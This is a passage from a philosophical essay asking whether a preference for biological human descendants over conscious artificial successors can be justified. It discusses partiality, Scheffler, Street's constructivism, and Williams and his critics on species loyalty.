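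The article also objects that anyone who gives extra weight to their own child has to draw an arbitrary line. If a parent may let two strangers' children die to save her own, but not a million, there must be some number at which this becomes wrong. The chooser has the same problem if she gives up Future D when *k*, the artificial beings' advantage in wellbeing, reaches 30 rather than 29. But this objection is weak, because a distinction can be real without having an exact boundary. Some men are bald, for example, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald.

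The table shows whether each theory gives the chooser a special reason to favor someone, beyond the reasons everyone has to care about that person's wellbeing.

| Theory | Her daughter | The robot she helped to raise | Her descendant in 300 years | An unrelated human in 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Yes | Yes | Only if the family line is one of her projects | Only if one of her projects involves such people |
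| Relationships | Yes | Yes, if people can have real relationships with robots | No, they share no history | No, they share no history |
| Individuals | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | No relationship makes the descendant's value a special reason | No relationship makes the human's value a special reason |
| Utilitarian | Yes, in practice | Yes, in practice, if it needs her care | No | No |

Lange thinks it is an open question whether relationships with robots can justify partiality. Even if they can, the chooser's love for one robot doesn't give her a relationship with the inhabitants of Future S, most of whom she will never meet. Relationships therefore don't directly favor either future.

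### A chain of generations

The chooser may object that she is connected to her remote descendants through people she loves. She loves her daughter, who will love her own children, who will love theirs. If she should care about what matters most to her daughter, she has a reason to care about her grandchildren even before she meets them. Draper (2013) argues similarly in *Grandparents' Entitlements and Obligations* that grandparents' obligations come from their relationship with their own children, not from being grandparents. Repeating this reasoning for each generation would eventually give the chooser a reason to care about the tenth.

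Each step weakens the reason, since caring about someone doesn't mean caring equally about everyone they love. A more serious problem is that love can also connect people to beings who are not their descendants. If the chooser's daughter adopts a son, the chooser has the same reason to care about him. In Future S, the last human generation might raise artificial children and love them, and those children might do the same. A chain of love would then connect the chooser to the artificial beings alive in 300 years, even though they are not the chooser's biological descendants.

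Scheffler offers a way to extend concern to the distant future without relying on love for particular people. Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, argues that people's existing attachments give them reasons to want the chain of human generations to continue in good conditions. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, explain the four kinds of reason he describes:

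- **Interest.** Our lives would lose meaning if nobody lived after us, as Danaher's argument assumes. Medical research, for example, would lose much of its point.
- **Love.** People love humanity and would be sad to see it end, quite apart from their own projects.
- **Valuation.** People value things such as art, traditions and friendship, and valuing something involves wanting it to last.
- **Reciprocity.** Future people depend on us for the conditions they will live in, and we depend on them for the value of much of what we do.

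People without children can have these reasons as much as anyone. In the blog post *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, Crocker (2021) quotes Scheffler as denying importance to any "particular line of individual descent", including our own. But Scheffler does want future humans to be "causally related in familiar ways" to earlier humans, and the familiar way is reproduction. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, whom Scheffler quotes with approval, said more explicitly that he wanted there to be animals descended from members of his species, and he called this preference "unprincipled".

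Crocker tests whether Scheffler's reasons depend on reproduction. In one example, aliens kidnap the residents of a city and raise the residents' offspring without any knowledge of human culture. The offspring would be our biological relatives, but Crocker thinks we would have no reasons of interest, valuation or reciprocity to care how they fared. In another, humans have become infertile, and stranded aliens eagerly take up our culture and argue about whether Hamlet was really mad. The last humans might still regret that their species was ending, but less than if their culture were ending too. If the newcomers were artificial, Crocker thinks nearly everything would depend on whether they could be conscious, as the beings in Future S are.

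So three of Scheffler's four reasons could apply to Future S. Artificial researchers could finish our work, and artificial singers could sing our songs. One possible difficulty is that, as the philosopher R. Jay Wallace points out, human limitations give many activities their value. A marathon would mean little to runners who never got tired. But the same would be true of descendants whose genes had been edited to remove fatigue, so this is a reason to want successors who are *like* us, whether or not they descend from us.

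### Loving humanity

Love is the most promising of Scheffler's reasons for preferring Future D, because people who love something don't want to exchange it for something better. A father wouldn't swap his son for a happier boy. According to Meijers and Wolters, Scheffler thinks we are attached to things we already value, not to other things that could exist, however valuable. Someone who loves humanity can therefore turn down Future S+ without believing that artificial beings count for less. This is a better reply to Shiller than insisting that artificial beings are inferior, and it explains why the chooser might still prefer Future D even when *k* is large.

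*On the love for humanity and future generations* (2025) uses reactions to different possible futures to defend a qualified version of the claim that people love humanity. In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, Metz (2016) also thinks that attachment to humanity explains concern for its future better than the wish to contribute to it. This matters because people could contribute to the lives of artificial successors just as well, but an attachment to humanity might not transfer to them.

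Greaves, in her review *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*, objects that reasons of love mostly describe the fact that people care. If someone asks why she should worry about future generations, telling her that she loves humanity only makes her wonder why she should love it. If the answer is that future people matter, Greaves thinks we are back to the broadly utilitarian account. Meijers and Wolters add that such reasons are weak compared with moral ones, such as the wrongness of leaving people to live in misery. A weak reason could still settle a tie between Future D and Future S, but it might not outweigh a large gain in wellbeing in Future S+.

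It is also unclear whether humanity, as people love it, would end in Future S. Wallace argues that we love humanity not merely as a biological species but as one that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history. A group with a history can survive a complete change of members. A monastery may last for 800 years although none of its monks descends from another, because each generation teaches the next. Someone might likewise see the artificial beings of Future S as humanity's latest members, particularly if humans had raised them. Someone else might think that a species, unlike a monastery, can't continue without biological reproduction. Even so, she might not require future humans to descend from people alive now. Crocker thinks that love of our species would extend to humans cloned from Egyptian mummies, who would not descend from anyone living today.

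A person can avoid these doubts by making biological descent itself her project. She wants the unbroken line of reproduction that led to her, which is more than three billion years old, to continue through people now alive. Artificial successors can't carry on that project, even if they love human culture. But a defender of the project view must then explain why this project gives her a reason to favor biological descendants. If caring about a project is enough to give someone a reason, then some terrible projects give people reasons too. Crocker mentions that concern with lines of descent has led to assassination, war and genocide. If a project must also be worthwhile, she again has to claim that a biological line has value in itself, which Shiller and Danaher would deny.

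She might reply that a harmless project needs little justification. A stamp collector has a reason to complete her collection even if the world would be no worse without it. That seems right, and it would permit the chooser to prefer Future D, at least where the two futures are equally good. But it wouldn't give her a duty to continue her line. People don't choose the lines they are born into, so such a duty would face what Lange calls the voluntarist objection, that it is unreasonable to burden people with special duties they did nothing to take on. Her project also wouldn't give her neighbor, who has no interest in lineage, any reason to share her preference.

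## Can an evolved preference be rationally endorsed if no moral truth supports it?

A chooser who makes the biological line her own project may not care whether it is supported by a moral truth independent of what people value. If her preference for Future D doesn't aim at such a truth, natural selection can't have led her away from it, and the debunking argument loses much of its force. But she still has to decide whether to be guided by the preference once she knows where it came from, and what it entitles her to ask of other people.

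### How valuing could come before value

Street uses her dilemma for realists to argue for antirealism. On her view, everyone starts with a large collection of attitudes, such as hating to break their bones, treasuring their children's lives, and thinking they should help those who help them. She holds that what is valuable depends on these attitudes, however scientists explain their origins.

Street illustrates this with constructivism. On this view, a person has a reason to do something if they would still judge that they did in reflective equilibrium, the state they would reach by testing all their value judgments against one another and resolving the conflicts. It is then no coincidence that broken bones are bad and that people evolved to think so. Natural selection gave people the attitude, and the attitude makes the judgment true as long as the judgment survives testing against everything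 else they value. Street says that nothing was valuable before life began.

People can still be wrong about their reasons. Street's example is a man who thinks it is acceptable to treat someone worse for belonging to another group. He is mistaken if he would give up this judgment in reflective equilibrium. So the chooser can't settle the matter just by saying that she wants Future D.

A preference can also give someone a reason that other reasons outweigh. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. His enjoyment counts slightly against letting the leg heal, but he should let it heal, because he needs to walk to do most of what matters to him. The chooser's preference for descendants might likewise give her a real reason that her other aims outweigh.

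Street adds that any good scientific explanation of people's values, not only a Darwinian one, could raise the realist's problem. Her solution also applies to all such explanations, which helps the chooser because nobody knows whether the preference for biological descendants comes from care for children, hostility to outsiders or norms about lineage. On Street's view, the preference could give the chooser a reason in any of these cases.

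The drawback is that people will have different reasons. If the chooser's neighbor would remain indifferent to descent however long he reflected, he has no reason to favor Future D and isn't making a mistake. The chooser also couldn't say that Shiller was mistaken if his values, fully worked out, supported artificial replacement.

Some philosophers find this unacceptable. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) describes an objection by the bioethicist Julian Savulescu to a similar view held by Bernard Williams. Savulescu argues that, on this view, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them, so "anything could go". Grau replies that Williams doesn't base reasons on present desires alone. For Williams, a person has a reason to do something if sound deliberation could lead her to it from her existing motivations, which include her loyalties, projects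 and patterns of emotion. A neglectful father may therefore have a reason to care about his children even if he hasn't noticed it.

This reduces the problem, but a father with no such motivation would still have no reason to feed his child, which is hard to accept. It is much easier to accept that someone has no reason to care about descendants ten generations away, so the chooser loses little by adopting an antirealist view.

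### A preference for one's own kind

Some opponents of AI successionism concede that a theory of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. They oppose replacement because they prefer their own kind, a preference they think biology has hardwired into them. They also prefer their relatives to random people with similar traits, and they wouldn't sterilize or kill their relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. If human extinction were nearly certain anyway, they would think it worth building a good successor, but they object to being told that they should choose extinction.

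The example about relatives is persuasive partly because killing or sterilizing people is terrible even if they are strangers. Nobody is killed or sterilized in Future S, so a closer comparison would be relatives who decide not to have children and grow old with artificial companions. Someone who would be sad about this, but not horrified, and who wouldn't interfere, still has the preference for biological descendants.

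People who hold this position can accept enormous changes. Humans descend from apes, and few people wish that the apes had stayed as they were. They could likewise accept descendants just as different from us, provided that each generation comes from the one before and endorses the change. This reasoning would not extend to a case in which chimpanzees raised llamas for meat until the llamas became clever and good, peacefully sterilized the chimpanzees and took over.

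Even a computer simulation might be acceptable. If people uploaded themselves and their families, thousands of generations could live and reproduce there in a short time, and the last could return to repopulate the world. Every generation would have to live a full life, because parents value their children for themselves, not as a means to grandchildren. But someone who accepts this future wants each generation to grow out of the last, which isn't quite the descent preference, because simulated reproduction isn't biological.

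Requiring each generation's approval doesn't rule out Future S, where each generation could gladly raise more artificial children than the one before. Approval also offers less protection than it seems to, because later generations may approve of what they have become only after the changes have altered their standards too. Adults are often glad of changes in themselves that they would have resisted fifteen years earlier.

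### Which inherited preferences should people keep?

Critics of this position point out that people also seem to have an innate impulse to defeat and hurt anyone who opposes them, and that they rightly try to restrain it. Having an impulse is therefore different from endorsing it. Defenders answer that aggression undermines people's other aims in modern life, while people can keep a preference for their own kind without giving up much else.

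Whether that is true depends on what else someone wants. A person who also hopes for as much happiness and as many kinds of mind as possible may have to sacrifice some of that hope to fill the world with humans. The exchange suggests three questions that the chooser can ask about her preference:

- Would she keep it if she fully understood where it came from?
- Does it fit with the other things she values?
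- What would acting on it cost other people?

Learning where the preference came from may change how she feels about it, even though it doesn't prove that the preference is a mistake. She may be happy to keep it if it grew out of love for her children, but ashamed of it if it grew out of the tribalism that Jaquet blames for speciesism. She may also find that she has been imagining her descendants as children who look like her daughter, when a descendant in the tenth generation might look nothing like either of them. Only she can check whether the preference fades when she pictures such a person, which would show that it depended on a misunderstanding.

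Hopster argues that people should treat like cases alike unless they can point to a morally relevant difference. He discusses the principle that pain matters more if it belongs to a human, and objects that a racist could invent a similar principle about the pain of white men. Giving equal weight to equal interests fits better with the fairness that most people already value.

The chooser can reply that people also value favoritism within families. But most of the usual reasons for that favoritism don't apply to remote descendants, who share no history with her and have no special need of her. Her preference may have grown out of family feeling, but it now concerns a large group of strangers, and she has to decide whether it is more like a mother's love or loyalty to a race.

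If she decides that it is closer to love, choosing Future D over Future S conflicts with little else that she wants, because wellbeing is the same in both. Choosing Future D over Future S+, however, means giving up some wellbeing. Suppose she was willing to give up 30 points per person for the sake of descent, but then realizes on reflection that 20 of those points came from imagining babies and from a lingering doubt that artificial beings could really be happy. Her preference for descent would remain but be weaker, and she would choose Future S+ once *k* passed 10 rather than 30.

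On the third question, aggression hurts people who exist, while the artificial beings would never exist if the chooser got Future D. Someone might answer that people who exist are often very glad that they do, so anyone who cares about happiness should also care about the happiness she could create. This answer matters most for Future S+, where there would be more happiness.

The burden on people alive today is easier to overlook. In Future S, people freely choose to have fewer children, so Future D requires some of them to have more. The chooser can have children herself and encourage others to do the same. But if she were willing to force them to, her preference would be objectionable for the same reason as the impulse to hurt opponents. She would also harm others if artificial beings already existed and she denied them a place in the world.

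On Street's view, this harm counts against the preference only if the chooser would care about other people in reflective equilibrium, as nearly everyone would. Someone who would not care about them might have no reason to hold back from acting on the preference, though everyone else would have good reason to stop him.

### Loyalty to the human species

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2008) defends a preference for humans in general. He denies that the universe has a point of view from which human beings could matter more or less than anything else. People who favor humans need only mean that humans are "more important to us". For example, if we hear that a fire has trapped human beings in a building, we send help without first asking what they are like.

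Critics such as Peter Singer compare favoring humans to racism. Williams sees a difference. When racists and sexists had to defend themselves, they usually made the false claim that their victims were less intelligent or less moral, while people who favor humans rarely offer any further reason. Savulescu objects that a racist could also drop the excuses and treat race itself as a reason. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, not how they must work. But Savulescu's objection is still good, because such a racist would be no more justified than before. Williams himself admits that favoring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

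He makes a better point about animals. They can't ask for a justification, so the only question is how humans should treat them. That wouldn't be true of intelligent aliens or the artificial beings in Future S.

Williams therefore imagines that aliens arrive who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture is destructive, so they plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters to appeal to species loyalty with a slogan like "Defend humanity". Williams thinks people already have this ethical idea, but don't need to spell it out because no other creature on Earth could appeal to its own species in reply.

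Singer sides with the collaborators, at least in principle. In a passage Grau quotes, he considers a fair and well-informed judge who decides that only the removal of our species can prevent much greater injustice and misery. He finds this hard to imagine, but thinks people should then reject their tribal instincts and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Savulescu accepts self-interest as a justification for resisting aliens who want to kill us, but he also says we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau objects that the appeal to self-interest doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether resistance could be *morally* justified.

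The resisters in Williams's example don't need loyalty to their species to object to the aliens' plan. The aliens intend to change people's minds without their consent, and anyone who values freedom can object to that, just as they would if a human government tried it. Nobody in Future S does this. Much of the sympathy people feel for the resisters may come from the coercion, so the example supports the chooser less than it first seems to.

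Williams also attacks the impartial point of view from which Future S+ seems better. Utilitarians sometimes imagine an observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. Williams thinks this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that people really guided by it would destroy the planet if they could. Singer and Savulescu answer that the observer would take on everyone's happiness too. Grau doubts this would be much consolation, and compares the case to the scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* where Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child. Whoever is right, the observer's nightmare is no reason to prefer Future D. If the artificial beings in Future S+ have better lives because they suffer less, the observer would have less to endure there.

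Savulescu's most frequent objection is that species membership is arbitrary, since it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon, and expects we wouldn't be very bothered. Grau agrees, but thinks this shows only that people care about an everyday idea of humanity, which would include the silicon people, rather than the biologist's idea of a species. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu.

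Grau's reply defends Williams well, but it makes Williams's view less useful to the chooser. If people made of silicon can be human in the sense that matters, then perhaps artificial beings whom humans have raised can be too. Loyalty to humanity would then give her no reason to prefer Future D.

### A weaker partiality for humans

In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) consider whether partiality for humanity could be reasonable in some form. They change the details of Williams's burning building. If the humans inside are permanently unconscious, people seem to have much less reason to mobilize everything they have to save them. If a rescuer can save either an unconscious human or a benevolent alien with the mental capacities of a person, the three philosophers think she should save the alien. Favoring the human seems permissible only when the human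 is also a person.

Pugh and colleagues suggest that this last preference could be justified by the biological and cultural history through which humans, and only humans, developed their distinctive capacities together. The reasons this history provides would be weak, and would apply only after people had met their duties to persons of every species. They also admit that the account needs more defense. It would be wrong to favor one's own race or sex when rescuing others, so belonging to the same group isn't enough to justify partiality. If nothing makes membership of the human species valuable, partiality for humans may be no better than racism.

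The choice between two persons in a fire resembles the choice between Futures D and S, so this account might permit the chooser to favor Future D. Its implications for Future S+ are less clear. Duties to persons come first, but the inhabitants of Future S+ don't exist yet, so none of them needs rescue. The appeal to history doesn't clearly favor descendants either, because neither population took part in the history that produced human capacities, and both could inherit its results.

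Pugh and colleagues also discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something better could replace them. In their example, a family keeps an old dining table because of the conversations they have had around it. Cohen felt similarly about human beings. He wouldn't want to remove all our bad features, such as envy, partly because they belong to the creatures we cherish. But he accepted that a large enough gain could justify replacing something, though people might rightly mourn the loss. The chooser could likewise switch to Future S+ when *k* is high enough and still regret the end of the human line.

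A person's preference for biological successors may just be status quo bias. To find out, she could imagine that artificial beings have held the world for 10,000 years and that someone proposes to replace them with biological humans. If she would rather keep the artificial beings, she values the existing population, whatever its descent.

### What a personal preference can justify

On Street's view, at least, if the chooser still endorses her preference after all this, she has a reason to pursue it. She can have children, teach them their family history and look for people who want the same. None of this requires anyone else to agree that descent matters.

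She can also ask others to take her wishes into account. Some utilitarians think that what matters is satisfying the preferences of people who exist, and on their view her wish counts simply because she has it. But a neighbor's wish for artificial heirs counts for the same reason. Counting wishes would favor Future D if most people strongly wanted it, and Future S if they came to want that instead.

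People might not have to choose between biological descendants and artificial successors, because some people could have the former while others made the latter, and the two could share the world. This would satisfy someone who wants her descendants to have a place in the future, but not someone who wants *only* descendants to inherit it. Some disagreements would also remain however people divided the world. A person who believes that a distant community is making its artificial minds suffer won't be satisfied by her own community treating them well, or by getting more land or money.

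Deciding the future for everyone requires a stronger justification, whichever future someone favors. People in Future D could still make artificial successors later, while it might be very hard to bring back human descendants in Future S. That gives even people who don't care about descent a reason to wait before choosing Future S, though not a reason to rule it out forever.

Partiality towards one's own family can't justify this preference, because each person's partiality favors a different family. The chooser's own line would also make up very little of Future D, since even 1,024 descendants in a population of 8 billion would be only about one person in 8 million. If she cares only about her own line, she should be just as satisfied if those 1,024 people lived among 8 billion artificial beings.

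Families could still agree to support Future D, since each would get what it wanted:

| Future | The chooser's line | Her neighbor's line |
|---|---|---|
| All family lines continue (Future D) | Continues | Continues |
| Only the chooser's line continues, among artificial beings | Continues | Ends |
| No family line continues (Future S) | Ends | Ends |

But this would be a bargain between people with different aims. The chooser's only reason to insist on Future D instead of the second future in the table would be that she may need her neighbor's help. If artificial beings became more powerful than her neighbor, she might do better to bargain with them. People with no descendants would gain nothing from the agreement.

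Loyalty to everyone now alive doesn't lead to Future D either. Someone with this loyalty might want to develop AI quickly in the hope of medical advances that could save lives, even if this made Future S more likely. To care about the whole species for centuries to come, she needs a further loyalty, such as the one Williams describes, which isn't loyalty to biological descent.

People with different families might more easily agree on a rule that lets everyone favor their own family. That rule would protect the chooser's freedom to have children and to hope that her line continues. It would also protect people who decide not to have children, as people in Future S eventually do.
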